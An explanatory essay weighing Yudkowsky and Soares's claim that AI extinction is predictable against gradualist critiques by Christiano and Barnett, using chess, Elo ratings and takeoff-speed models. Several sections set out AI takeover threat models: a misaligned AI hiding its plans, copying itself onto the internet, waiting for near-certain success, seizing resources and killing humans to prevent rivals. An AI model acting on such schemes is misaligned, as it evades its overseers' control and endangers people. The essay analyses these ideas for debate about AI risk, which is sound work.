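# Predicting where advanced AI ends up without predicting how it gets there

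## What is being claimed about the end and the path of AI development

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. Nobody has built it yet, but some AI companies openly plan to. People who worry about the result disagree over how much anyone can know about it beforehand. Much of that disagreement is about the claim that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points.

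Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for years that he can say with confidence how the creation of superintelligence would end, though he says he knows much less about the years before it. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide halt to frontier AI. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, makes the same argument with him in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They usually illustrate it with chess. In the book's online supplement, under the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they write that they could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human player, but could easily predict that it would beat them.

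Two of the main doubters are Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate jobs. In a live chat debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand", which left him unable to tell what the model ruled out. Commenting on a strategy announcement by MIRI (2024), Barnett wrote that the sentence about endpoints "seems like a cop-out", because forecasters usually find the near future easier to predict than the far future.

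The dispute goes back to late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event nicknamed "foom". MIRI later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky went through that essay passage by passage on 14 September 2021 and then debated Christiano directly; MIRI published the logs late that year. The exchange under MIRI's announcement followed in 2024, and the book in September 2025. On 25 November 2025, Barnett and two Mechanize colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, replied to the book with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

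### Endpoint, path and takeoff

An endpoint is the state a process settles into, which here means whatever follows once somebody has built AI far more capable than people. Human extinction would be one endpoint, and a prosperous world that people still run, with very capable machines working for them, would be another. The path, or trajectory, is the order, timing and character of the events that lead there. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, lists things that could be part of the path, including job losses, chatbot companions, deepfake scams and bioterrorism incidents. In the chess example, the win is the endpoint and the moves are the path.

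The disputed sentence only compares how predictable the endpoint and the path are. The endpoint could be easier to predict than the path and still be very hard to predict. Yudkowsky needs it to be predictable enough to justify near-certainty, and in the 2021 debate he suggested why it might be. He told Christiano that his more confident statements concern what happens after AI has climbed out of "the metaphorical atmosphere and the turbulence subsides". In this picture, early minds are strange in ways nobody can foresee, and much more powerful ones behave more regularly.

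Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, but definitions differ over what to measure. *AI Takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, defines it as beginning at some threshold of ability, often "human-level", and ending when the AI is capable enough to control the fate of civilization. AI Impacts, a research group, instead defines it as AI's transition from having a little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. Takeoff can happen at different times under the two definitions, because an AI might become very capable inside a laboratory some time before it changed anything outside.

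Definitions of takeoff speed also differ. AI Impacts cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano wanted a definition that an economist could check afterwards. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. An economy growing at 5% a year takes about 14 years to double. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore extremely fast by historical standards, and would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

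### The discontinuity view and the gradualist view

Two views of the path underlie the argument over endpoints. On the discontinuity view, AI's effects jump at a threshold, so the world has no nearly equal system before the dangerous one arrives. Yudkowsky gave the starkest version in 2021. He expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until everybody falls over dead in three seconds, with no AI-driven boom in between.

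Yudkowsky accepted that the dangerous system would have technical ancestors. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, he said, but not prototypes that flew 80% slower. In his view, the ancestors may contain nearly all of the technology and still have almost no effect on the world, because they fall short of the threshold. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI and each gain helps produce the next, is one way AI could cross it. "Foom" is the very fast version of this process. Yudkowsky added that his view does not depend on any single scenario of this kind.

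On the gradualist view, AI's usefulness and effects grow through many intermediate steps, each visible before the next. In Christiano's example, the world would get "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming very significantly well before anything world-ending arrived. Eventually AI would double the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to one year.

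The label "slow takeoff" misleadingly suggests that gradualists expect a calm transition. They expect powerful AI to have dramatic, visible effects before it could take over the world. On Christiano's account, slightly weaker systems would already have transformed the world by then, and trillions of dollars would be going into the industry. The two camps also overlap somewhat. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's own probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

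The two views matter here because they differ on how much an observer can learn from a quiet run of years about what comes next. The observer should learn a lot if the gradualist view is right, but very little if the discontinuity view is right.

### Four claims about the endpoint

People who say that the endpoint is predictable may have any of four claims in mind.

1. **Possibility:** superintelligence is physically possible.
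2. **Arrival:** somebody will build it if nobody stops them.
3. **Control:** once it exists, it would end up in charge, and people would not.
4. **Extinction:** it would kill everyone.

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that advanced AI is possible. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no law of physics requires silicon minds to remain inferior to biological ones, and that airplanes and nuclear weapons also looked unattainable before people built them.

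The arrival claim needs more support, because many possible things never get built. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the declared plans of AI companies, the profits on offer and the prospect of AI that automates AI research. Their critics largely agree about where AI is heading. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which the same three Mechanize founders published about seven weeks before their critical essay, argues that autonomous agents which fully substitute for human labor "will inevitably be created" because they are so much more useful than tools that merely assist people. An AI that can do anyone's job is not yet a superintelligence, so this falls somewhat short of the arrival claim. But it is still a confident forecast of an endpoint, so Barnett can't consistently object to Yudkowsky on the grounds that nobody may ever make such forecasts.

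Predictions about control concern what the AI would do rather than what people will build. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's one "easy call" is that people who build superhuman AI lose control of it by default. The chess example also belongs here because it is about who wins.

It does not settle what winning involves, and that is the gap between control and extinction. When Stockfish wins, the game is over and the loser goes home. In the 2024 exchange Barnett asked whether an AI that "wins" merely ends up with more resources than people have, or kills them all. Both would count as victories, and they are very different for the losing side. MIRI's answer in 2024 was the extinction claim at full strength. The announcement describes it as a "central truth", which policymakers must come to understand, that misaligned smarter-than-human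 systems will kill everyone. (Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend.)

### What Barnett accepts and what he rejects

MIRI announced that it aimed to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Barnett replied that, as he understood it, several people at MIRI put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% if there is no global pause, while he put it below 20%.

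Another commenter defended MIRI with an analogy to flight. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would one day fly, centuries before anyone knew what an airplane would look like, because birds showed that flight was possible. The commenter argued that human brains show the same about intelligence, and that it would be odd if evolution had already reached the maximum. Barnett agreed with nearly all of this. He accepted that superintelligence is physically possible and could be dangerous, and that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict than intermediate points. If Yudkowsky meant only that superintelligence is possible, that somebody will one day develop it and that people should be cautious when they do, Barnett wrote, "then I don't disagree". But he had not seen a reasonable defense of the sentence about endpoints as applied to Yudkowsky's "doom model", meaning his claims about control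 and extinction and his high confidence in them.

Barnett and Yudkowsky can agree on everything the da Vinci example supports and still differ by a factor of four or more on the chance of extinction this century. If superintelligence is possible, and we ignore routes to extinction that don't involve an AI taking control, that chance is the product of three factors: the chance that superintelligence arrives, the chance that an AI takes control if it does, and the chance of extinction if an AI takes control. For the product to exceed 80%, the three factors must average at least about 93%. Barnett's figure is compatible with certainty that superintelligence will arrive, as long as the other two factors multiply to less than 20%.

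When someone criticizes confidence that AI will cause extinction, others in the debate repeatedly reply by arguing that extinction is possible. The reply is correct but doesn't answer the criticism. An argument that endpoints are predictable has to specify which endpoint, and evidence for a weaker claim doesn't support a stronger one just because both concern the end of the same process.

### A forecast with an "if" in it

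The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a conditional. The full version, which Kraus quotes, adds two qualifications. It says that everyone on Earth will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. This sentence doesn't predict that anyone will build a superintelligence. It could still be true if governments permanently banned the technology next year. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book to bring about a halt.

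Yudkowsky and Soares make a separate claim that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", as Kraus quotes them, but they don't say when. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, another page of the supplement, they divide forecasts into easy calls and hard calls and put timing among the hard ones. Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, the first person to foresee nuclear chain reactions correctly. In 1939 he wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have told it that the first one would be ready for testing in six years. They write that AI of this sort may take another ten years, or the breakthrough may come tomorrow.

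The book's conditional is also stronger than MIRI's 2024 statement. That statement concerns *misaligned* systems, so a reader could accept it and still expect engineers to avoid misalignment. The book's condition concerns how people build the AI, so its forecast includes the claim that present methods produce misaligned superintelligence. This condition also makes the forecast depend on one feature of the path. The forecast would not cover a superintelligence that people built by a very different method or after a great advance in understanding, though the phrase "anything remotely like" leaves the boundary vague. A footnote in MIRI's announcement similarly says that never building smarter-than-human systems would be a tragedy and that people should build them once they know how to do so safely.

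The "if" also limits which events could refute the forecast. Years without a catastrophe don't contradict it, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. Nor would a superintelligence arriving much sooner or later than people expected. The forecast would be refuted outright only if somebody built a superintelligence by roughly present methods and people survived. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody will be alive after that test to record the result. This is what Barnett and colleagues have in mind when they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but no testable ones about the systems that come before.

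## The case that the end can be known when the path cannot

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish hard calls from easy calls in the introduction to their book, in a passage that Quirk quotes in a review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* If you buy a lottery ticket tomorrow, they can't predict your numbers or the winning ones, but they can predict that you won't win. If you drop an ice cube into a glass of hot water, they can't predict where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but they can predict that the cube will melt. They argue that good forecasting consists of finding the questions that "become easy calls when viewed from the right angle".

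Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed the results. Some are modest, such as the prediction a forecaster could have made in 1975 that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. Others make up the book's whole thesis: artificial minds will exceed human ones, a superintelligence could defeat humanity, it will not dutifully serve its makers, and it will repurpose the Earth, leaving no survivors. One easy call on the list was wrong. Anybody in 1972 would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant whose airliner broke up at about 10,000 meters, would die, but she lived. Yudkowsky and Soares offer her case as a ray of hope. So they use "easy call" to mean a very probable forecast that could still be wrong.

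Like the date, the method by which an AI would beat humanity is hard to predict, and so is nearly everything else that would make a good story. The middle part of the book tells a story anyway. In *One Extinction Scenario*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that it "isn't a prediction". Each choice in such a story may seem plausible by itself, but the whole story quickly becomes less likely as choices are added. A story with ten turns, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance of coming true, and one with twenty has about a 1% chance. They add that the outcome is often more predictable than the pathway "because many paths lead to the same destination". Where they could, they gave the story more than one way to continue.

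### Changing the middle of the story

Probability theory gives this argument an exact form. List the possible paths, and the chance of the ending is:

P(end) = P(path 1) × P(end | path 1) + P(path 2) × P(end | path 2) + …

If an outcome has at least a 95% chance on every path AI development might take, its overall chance is at least 95%, however likely each path is. A forecaster can therefore be 95% sure of the outcome without knowing which path the world will take. They can test the forecast by varying the events along the way and checking whether the outcome becomes less likely.

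Yudkowsky did this several times in his 2021 comments on Christiano's essay. As Yudkowsky and Christiano record, he granted one intermediate event after another and asked what difference it would make:

- Fairly crude language models persuade voters and politicians in a few rich countries to open their borders and allow more housing. The world economy doubles in four years, as Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires.
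- A company sells a superhuman translator for six months before the end and makes a lot of money.
- A shallow AI, well short of general intelligence, has huge effects on the world.
- The operators of an early AI see it avoiding actions that they would detect as bad. They take fright, back off and try to align it.

He replied "EVERYONE STILL DIES" to the open borders and the translator, and he asked how the shallow AI changed the fact that we all die. He expected the frightened operators to fail at alignment. If they then held back, he expected somebody else to go ahead and destroy the world.

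The economic examples illustrate his point well, since a rich world with excellent translation software is no better protected against a superintelligence than a poor one. They are easy cases, though, because they don't affect his reasons for expecting the ending. The frightened operators are a harder case, which ends the same way only because he assumes that alignment fails and that nobody can stop the next project. He accepts that some paths end differently. His forecast in these discussions excludes AI that people have made "corrigible", meaning willing to accept correction, and he allowed that sensible developers might hold back until they could do something that prevents the world from ending. The forecast therefore holds across paths that leave a few key premises unchanged, and it is only as reliable as those premises.

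### Slide, edge and fall

Yudkowsky uses the image of an atmosphere to separate the part of the story he can't predict from the part he thinks he can. He expected events to get choppier for a while once "all hell starts to break loose", and to clear up only as AI rose above the turbulence. In September 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds AI safety research, asked him about the shape of the boundary between the two parts. The exchange appears in a collection of follow-up discussions by Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky.

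Tallinn pictured a pit in the space of possible minds. Once an AI gets close enough to the edge, it is bound to go on improving, with catastrophic results. He and Yudkowsky ended up with three terms:

- On the *slide*, AI becomes more capable in strange and interesting ways, for example because developers add computing power or train it for longer.
- At the *edge*, it becomes able to carry its own improvement through to superintelligence.
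- The *fall* is that final climb, which the metaphor turns upside down.

Yudkowsky said his model strongly implies that an AI which slides far enough goes over the edge, but doesn't strongly constrain how fast it slides. He thought the slide could last months or "maybe even a couple of years", though he didn't expect the fall to take years.

The position of the edge is vague. Yudkowsky's reference point was the mathematician John von Neumann. He wrote that an AI well above von Neumann's level is "clearly enough", and he was less sure about AIs further below that level. He also warned Tallinn not to be reassured by this uncertainty, since an AI somewhat dumber than a human might be enough too. His most confident claim therefore covers only minds above the best human ones. Below that level, his model allows but does not require an extended period in which half-capable AIs affect the Earth.

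He also sketched what a misaligned AI might do on the way down:

1. It plots openly, because it hasn't realized that it should hide its plans.
2. It hides and bides its time.
3. It escapes, perhaps by copying itself onto the internet.
4. It passes the point where it would probably win, but waits to improve its odds.
5. It acts, once further waiting would cost more than the added certainty is worth.

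These phases could come in a different order, and some might not happen at all. An AI might flee early because it expected its operators to erase it, or it might never need to copy itself elsewhere because they had already given it whatever it asked for. Yudkowsky wrote that the plot of this science-fiction movie is "not robust in the way that the predicted ending is robust". Tallinn agreed with much of this. He replied that once an AI is hiding and biding its time, the prophecy has come true for practical purposes, however the rest of history plays out. But he was much less clear about how a system produced by machine learning would get from plotting openly to hiding, and he asked for a concrete example.

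We can't follow the ice cube's molecules because there are too many of them. The phases give a different reason for not knowing an AI's path, which is that an AI that expected resistance would have a motive to hide it. Yudkowsky thought that people might notice nothing until the very end.

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky acknowledged a possible bias of his own. He said the plausible scenarios he sketches in arguments lean towards predictable endpoints and steps that look unavoidable. He suspected that real events could start earlier and more chaotically.

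### Why so many paths would end alike

Three premises do most of the work of joining the paths together. They concern self-improvement, training and resources.

**Minds above some level can keep improving.** Yudkowsky asked Tallinn to imagine von Neumann with access to his own source code, able to run some chains of thought at high speed and test changes on copies of himself. Yudkowsky thought such a person could very likely reach superintelligence, unless worries about damaging his own values made him cautious. In his comments on Christiano's essay, he compared this with a nuclear chain reaction, where a small difference in the multiplication factor (the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation) can greatly change the outcome. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has shrunk to about one 22,000th of its original size, while one with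 a factor of 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold.

The comparison shows that such a threshold is possible, but not that AI research has one. The factor in the example stays constant, whereas each improvement to an AI might make the next one harder to find. But the endpoint argument requires only that AI keep improving, at whatever speed, until it is far more capable than people, which is a much weaker claim than an explosion. Many gradualists accept that claim, including Christiano, whose projected doubling times for AI research also shrink quickly.

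**Training does not reliably install the intended aims.** Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow an AI rather than craft it. A modern model contains hundreds of billions of numbers called weights. A procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each one in whichever direction slightly improves the output. Developers understand this procedure, but they don't choose what forms inside the model.

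In the podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Greenberg (2025) raised the objection that chatbots mostly try to be helpful and that developers plainly controlled GPT-5 better than GPT-3. Soares replied that two theories predict this equally well. The AI may care about what its developers wanted, or it may care about something odd that overlaps with what they wanted during training. Good behavior in training can't distinguish these theories, so he looks at cases where their predictions differ. His main example was chatbots that encourage users who show signs of psychosis. When asked what to do with such a user, the same models say to recommend some sleep, but in real conversations they have called people the chosen one.

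Soares is right that good behavior is weak evidence when both theories predict it. But if strange behavior is evidence for strange drives, as he argues, then a steady decline in strange behavior must be at least some evidence against them. He could answer that a cleverer model hides its drives better, but then the odd cases would gradually stop being evidence either way.

**Having resources and not being stopped help an agent achieve almost any aim.** Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals, or convergent subgoals, because an agent has reason to pursue them whatever its final goal is. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* illustrates the resulting conflict with two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. They could in principle settle on red cubes, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they are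 probably in conflict over it.

Extinction could then follow in two ways. Soares told Greenberg that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Yudkowsky gave Tallinn a reason for an AI to kill people deliberately. Living humans could build another superintelligence, which would be a real rival, and killing them all is "probably resource-minimal" as a way to prevent that.

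The training premise carries the most weight. A superintelligence with exactly the aims its makers intended would also keep improving, and it would also want resources and dislike interference. It would then use its power for people's benefit. The other two premises support the forecast that such an AI would end up in charge, but they are silent on whether that would be a disaster. Quirk's reactions divide in the same place. He agrees that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. He is less persuaded that it would certainly decide to, or that it would fail to serve its creators. (He wants AI development to stop anyway, and doesn't much care whether the probability is 10% or 90%.)

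### Predicting a mind by its goal

The idea that one can predict what a clever agent will achieve without predicting what it will do is much older than the book. Yudkowsky set it out on 25 October 2008 in *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better instead affects the odds he gives on the result.

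He then describes a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if his friend lived in another part of town and took an entirely different route. If a coin starts on heads and somebody turns it over once a minute, we can also work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining a hundred flips. But unlike his belief about the drive, the rule that gives the coin's final position also gives every position on the way.

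Yudkowsky lists what he has to know to predict that his friend will get him to the airport in time for his flight. The friend must want him to catch it, plan well enough to get there, and know the city well enough to drive across it. The starting point doesn't matter. If Yudkowsky knows what his friend wants, how skilled his friend is, and how well that skill suits the surroundings, he doesn't need to know the route.

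An article in LessWrong's wiki calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and his editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. According to the article, people can't predict a smarter agent's exact actions, because anyone who could always predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue, but this doesn't leave people helpless. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the same point, that we become surer of how the game will end even as we become less sure of the program's next move.

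*Vingean uncertainty* makes the difference precise with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal option. If there are 20 and you know nothing, you can give each of them 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your predictions for every move are therefore the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you probably missed its strength, and your position is worse than you believed, whereas the same surprise from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

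This explains how a belief about the end can fail to follow from beliefs about the steps. For someone with unlimited computing power it would follow, because they could work out where every sequence of moves leads. It also follows in very simple games like tic-tac-toe, where a person who knows perfect play cannot lose, even to a superintelligence.

A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the 2008 essay, objected that a process can have unpredictable steps and a predictable total without any intelligence. Nobody can predict each toss of a fair coin, but in 10,000 tosses the share of heads will fall between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. The objection is correct, and it shows that an end can be predictable for two different reasons. Coin tosses average out because later tosses outnumber a run of tails, even though nothing corrects it. A driver's destination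 is predictable because the driver steers towards it and will look for another road if one is closed.

The lottery ticket and the ice cube belong with the coins, because almost all the possibilities lead to the same result. Chess and the airport belong with the driver. The argument about AI uses both kinds of reasoning. Soares's claim that an AI can succeed at training in lots of ways without wanting quite the right thing resembles the lottery, with good aims as the winning ticket. The claim that a superintelligence would then get its way resembles chess. Stockfish's record can support confidence in the second claim, but it is no evidence about which aims an AI would have. The lottery isn't much better evidence about aims, because its organizers make sure that no ticket has an advantage, whereas developers train AI to favor some aims over others. Estimating the probability of wrong aims therefore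 requires knowing how strongly training favors the right ones, as well as how many wrong ones there are.

### What a rating gap predicts

Chess players have a formula for the contest. In the Elo system, each player has a rating, and the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Only the difference between the ratings enters the formula:

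| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 70 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The best chess engines have ratings around 3600 and the best humans a little above 2800, although the gap is approximate because the two groups play in separate rating pools. The Elo formula predicts the engine's expected score from this gap alone, without any information about openings, tactics or moves. With a gap of 800 points, the exponent is −800/400 = −2, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

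In Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town player named Mr. Humman gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master rated 2400. A young woman tells him he would need a rating of 2330 for that, which agrees with the 70-point row above. He protests that no single number could summarize his style. She answers that Elo ratings require only that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first will probably beat the third. She says this is true of players even though it didn't have to be, and that it doesn't depend on there being a number inside anybody's head.

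Her answer defends Elo well, but it also shows what the AI case lacks. Chess ratings predict results because people have recorded enormous numbers of games and found that skill at chess is mostly a single ability. No such record exists for contests between humanity and a superintelligence. A superintelligence is better at mental tasks by definition, but we need separate support for the claim that this would decide a struggle for control of the world as reliably as an 800-point rating gap decides a chess game.

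### Barnett's questions about the chess game

Barnett objected, in the 2024 exchange under MIRI's announcement, that the chess analogy left too much unstated. He asked why creating an advanced AI should amount to playing a zero-sum game against it, why there should be only two sides, whether the AI wants to win at all, and what winning means. The rules of chess settle all four points, but outside chess each needs an argument.

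Chess is zero-sum because whatever one player gains the other loses, but people and AIs could often both gain, as buyers and sellers do. Yudkowsky's best available reply is the resource premise, which holds that an AI that can always use more energy and matter will eventually want the energy and matter that people live on. This makes the relationship competitive, though not zero-sum from the start. How soon the competition would become deadly depends on how much the AI wants and what it can get without a fight.

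Some argue that the path doesn't matter because the end is a contest between one powerful AI and everyone else. This already assumes something about the path, which determines how many sides there are. If the discontinuity view is right, the first dangerous system has no near-equal, and the two-player picture is reasonable. If the gradualist view is right, many slightly weaker AIs would already be at work, some perhaps on people's side. Those AIs might also join forces against people, so their presence doesn't guarantee safety.

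Yudkowsky's answer to Tallinn is more useful than the chess comparison on whether the AI wants to win. He distinguished a system that only repeats what worked before from one that imagines new actions and works out where they lead. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, already does the second in a narrow way. He strongly suspected that nobody could get an AI to design molecular machinery without this ability, because nobody can simulate that domain well enough to train an AI on a trillion attempts. An AI that plans its way to an outcome will treat obstacles to that outcome as problems to solve, and "wanting to win" needn't mean more than that. Scheming across many tasks takes more than planning within one. Yudkowsky listed long-term plotting as a separate stage, but he didn't count the step to it among the difficult ones.

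Yudkowsky has to argue, without support from the chess analogy, that an AI taking control and humans going extinct are nearly the same outcome. His reason is that a victorious AI would either consume what people need or remove them because they could build a rival.

Barnett might also have asked about the starting position. Both sides in chess begin with the same pieces, but an AI would begin with no army or factories, in a world where people own the power stations and can switch off the computers. The chess equivalent is a game at material odds, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon won a match 5–1 against the engine Komodo, which played without one of its knights. Versions of another engine, Leela, trained for such games have since done considerably better against strong humans, particularly at fast time controls. Greater skill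 can therefore make up for more missing material, but only up to a limit, since a perfect player with only a king loses to any competent beginner who has a king and a queen.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that the world allows far more kinds of action than a chessboard does. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Nobody can be that sure about a superintelligence acting in the world. According to Quirk, the book argues that it would probably use technology people didn't know was possible, much as the Aztecs faced guns. Quirk also points out that only one route to victory has to succeed. Ten routes with a 30% chance each would give the AI a 97% chance overall if they were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because one obstacle, such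 as a lack of laboratories, could block several routes at once.

The AI could also choose when to start, unlike a chess engine that is a knight down and has to move when its clock is running. On Yudkowsky's account, a misaligned AI would stay quiet and useful while its chance of success rose from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%, and people might spend that period giving it whatever it still lacked. This argument answers the problem of odds better than any appeal to raw intelligence, but it requires the AI to have such intentions and be able to hide them for that long.

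### When nobody knows the goal

In all of Yudkowsky's early examples, the agent's goal is known. Kasparov wants checkmate, and the friend wants to reach the airport. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can know what a superintelligence grown by current methods would want. By the standard of the 2008 essay, we should therefore be unable to predict where it ends up.

*Vingean uncertainty* argues that convergent subgoals make some predictions possible even when we don't know an agent's final goal. It gives the example of a huge alien machine whose purpose we don't know. If we see superconducting cables, we can guess that they move electrical power efficiently, and if the machine harvests and distributes energy well, we can infer that intelligent beings built it for some purpose. In the same way, Yudkowsky can predict that an AI will gather resources and protect itself without predicting how it will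 use those resources.

The example is not enough to support the argument about AI. We infer that there was some goal from the alien machine's cables, which we can observe, whereas with a future superintelligence we would have to infer what it will build, and how much of it, from an unknown goal. An efficient machine might use a little power or all the power on the planet.

AI Impacts examines how strongly an agent must pursue its goals for this reasoning to hold. It holds for a utility maximizer, an agent that ranks every outcome and always picks the action with the best expected result. Such an agent has reason to control anything that gives it leverage, potentially including all the resources in the universe, which makes a large class of goals deadly. AI Impacts questions whether other kinds of goal-directedness have the same effect. A system might reliably bring about some result in the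 situations it normally meets and still pass up most opportunities to secure it further. Most people treat most of their goals this way, such as when they want money but don't spend every waking hour trying to get more.

The content of the goal also matters, even for a maximizer. Killing everyone may be the easiest way to prevent a rival AI, but only an AI that doesn't value people's lives at all would choose a method by ease alone. If training left an AI with a modest preference for keeping people alive, it might put in a little more effort to disarm them instead. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect training to leave even a modest preference, so the argument depends on the training premise here too.

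In the airport example, pursuing a convergent subgoal is like stopping for gas. A passenger who has no idea where the driver is going can still predict that the car will stop for gas on a long trip. To get from this prediction about the path to one about the end, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that the AI's pursuit of resources would itself be fatal, because it would take so much that people could not survive, whatever its final goal.

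## The gradualist case that a theory must earn trust on the path

While Yudkowsky starts from what a superintelligence could do, Christiano works forward from existing AI, so he can make predictions about every year in between. He thinks anyone who wants their prediction of the end to be believed should also make predictions about those years.

### How AI overtakes people in Christiano's model

In the model Christiano gave in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, AI gradually becomes more useful in any given domain until its output is comparable to human output. The speed of takeoff then depends on how long AI takes to become twice as impactful. Christiano guessed that this would take about a year rather than weeks.

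For example, suppose human researchers make 100 units of progress every year, and AI contributes 1 unit in year 0 and doubles its contribution every year after that.

| Year | People | AI | Total | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 102 | 1% |
| 4 | 100 | 16 | 116 | 7% |
| 7 | 100 | 128 | 228 | 39% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 1,124 | 84% |

AI's contribution overtakes people's in year 7, but it doubles that year just as it did the year before. The total grows faster because AI, the fast-growing part, now makes up most of it. Christiano called this "a somewhat rapid change in derivative" at the crossover. People living through such a decade could easily feel that AI had suddenly taken off, even though its contribution had kept growing at the same rate.

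The AI in the table needs nearly seven years to go from 1% of the human contribution to matching it. If it doubled every week, this would take less than seven weeks. Christiano asked why AI should overtake people only when it can double its capability in ten seconds, rather than earlier, when doubling took a year. Before anyone has a system that could take off in a day, somebody should have one that could take off in a month, and that slower system would already be outpacing human researchers. AI could take off at full speed from the start only if the slower systems never exist or are nearly useless.

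Christiano compared this to culture, which overtook genetic evolution when it became about as fast, without first having to become infinitely fast. Yudkowsky asked when exactly hominid intelligence had been as fast as evolution. He said he lived in a mental world "full of weird prototypes" and wasn't sure he could translate "roughly as fast as the humans" into his own terms.

### Why usefulness should grow smoothly

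The table assumes smooth growth, which Christiano expects for mostly economic reasons. Developers are trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution did not select apes for usefulness, so he expects AI's usefulness to improve fairly steadily with effort. He also thinks developers usually build the first version of a technology somewhat before it can have a large impact, then improve it gradually until it does. There would be a jump if the first version were already good enough to change the world.

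His example was Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in 2021. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano agreed that it was a radically better demonstration than anything before it, but said it was still not useful. A technology can surprise people in demonstrations while having almost no effect on anyone's work.

*Takeoff speeds* also argues that investors who understand the potential profits will fund the intermediate steps toward an AI that could take over the world. If a certain sum would buy such an AI, someone could have raised half that sum six months earlier to build one that merely transformed the world, and would have made enormous profits for those six months.

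Christiano applied the same reasoning to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that Yudkowsky cited as a break in the trend of computer Go. Few people had spent much on Go before DeepMind put a large team on it, he argued, and neglected things are easier to improve, though he admitted that he didn't know the details well. He guessed that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and development in 2021, and he expected something more like trillions before takeoff. A project trying to leap ahead then would have to outdo an enormous industry that was already trying hard.

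Among other answers, Yudkowsky asked which earlier company had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. He also argued that laws and bureaucracy would stop half-capable AI from transforming the economy. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months.

The Amazon example does little to weaken Christiano's claim, because the claim is about industries and Yudkowsky conceded that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest technology. The point about bureaucracy is stronger, because bureaucracy could keep AI's economic effects small for years while its abilities grew, even if every developer wanted to sell something useful.

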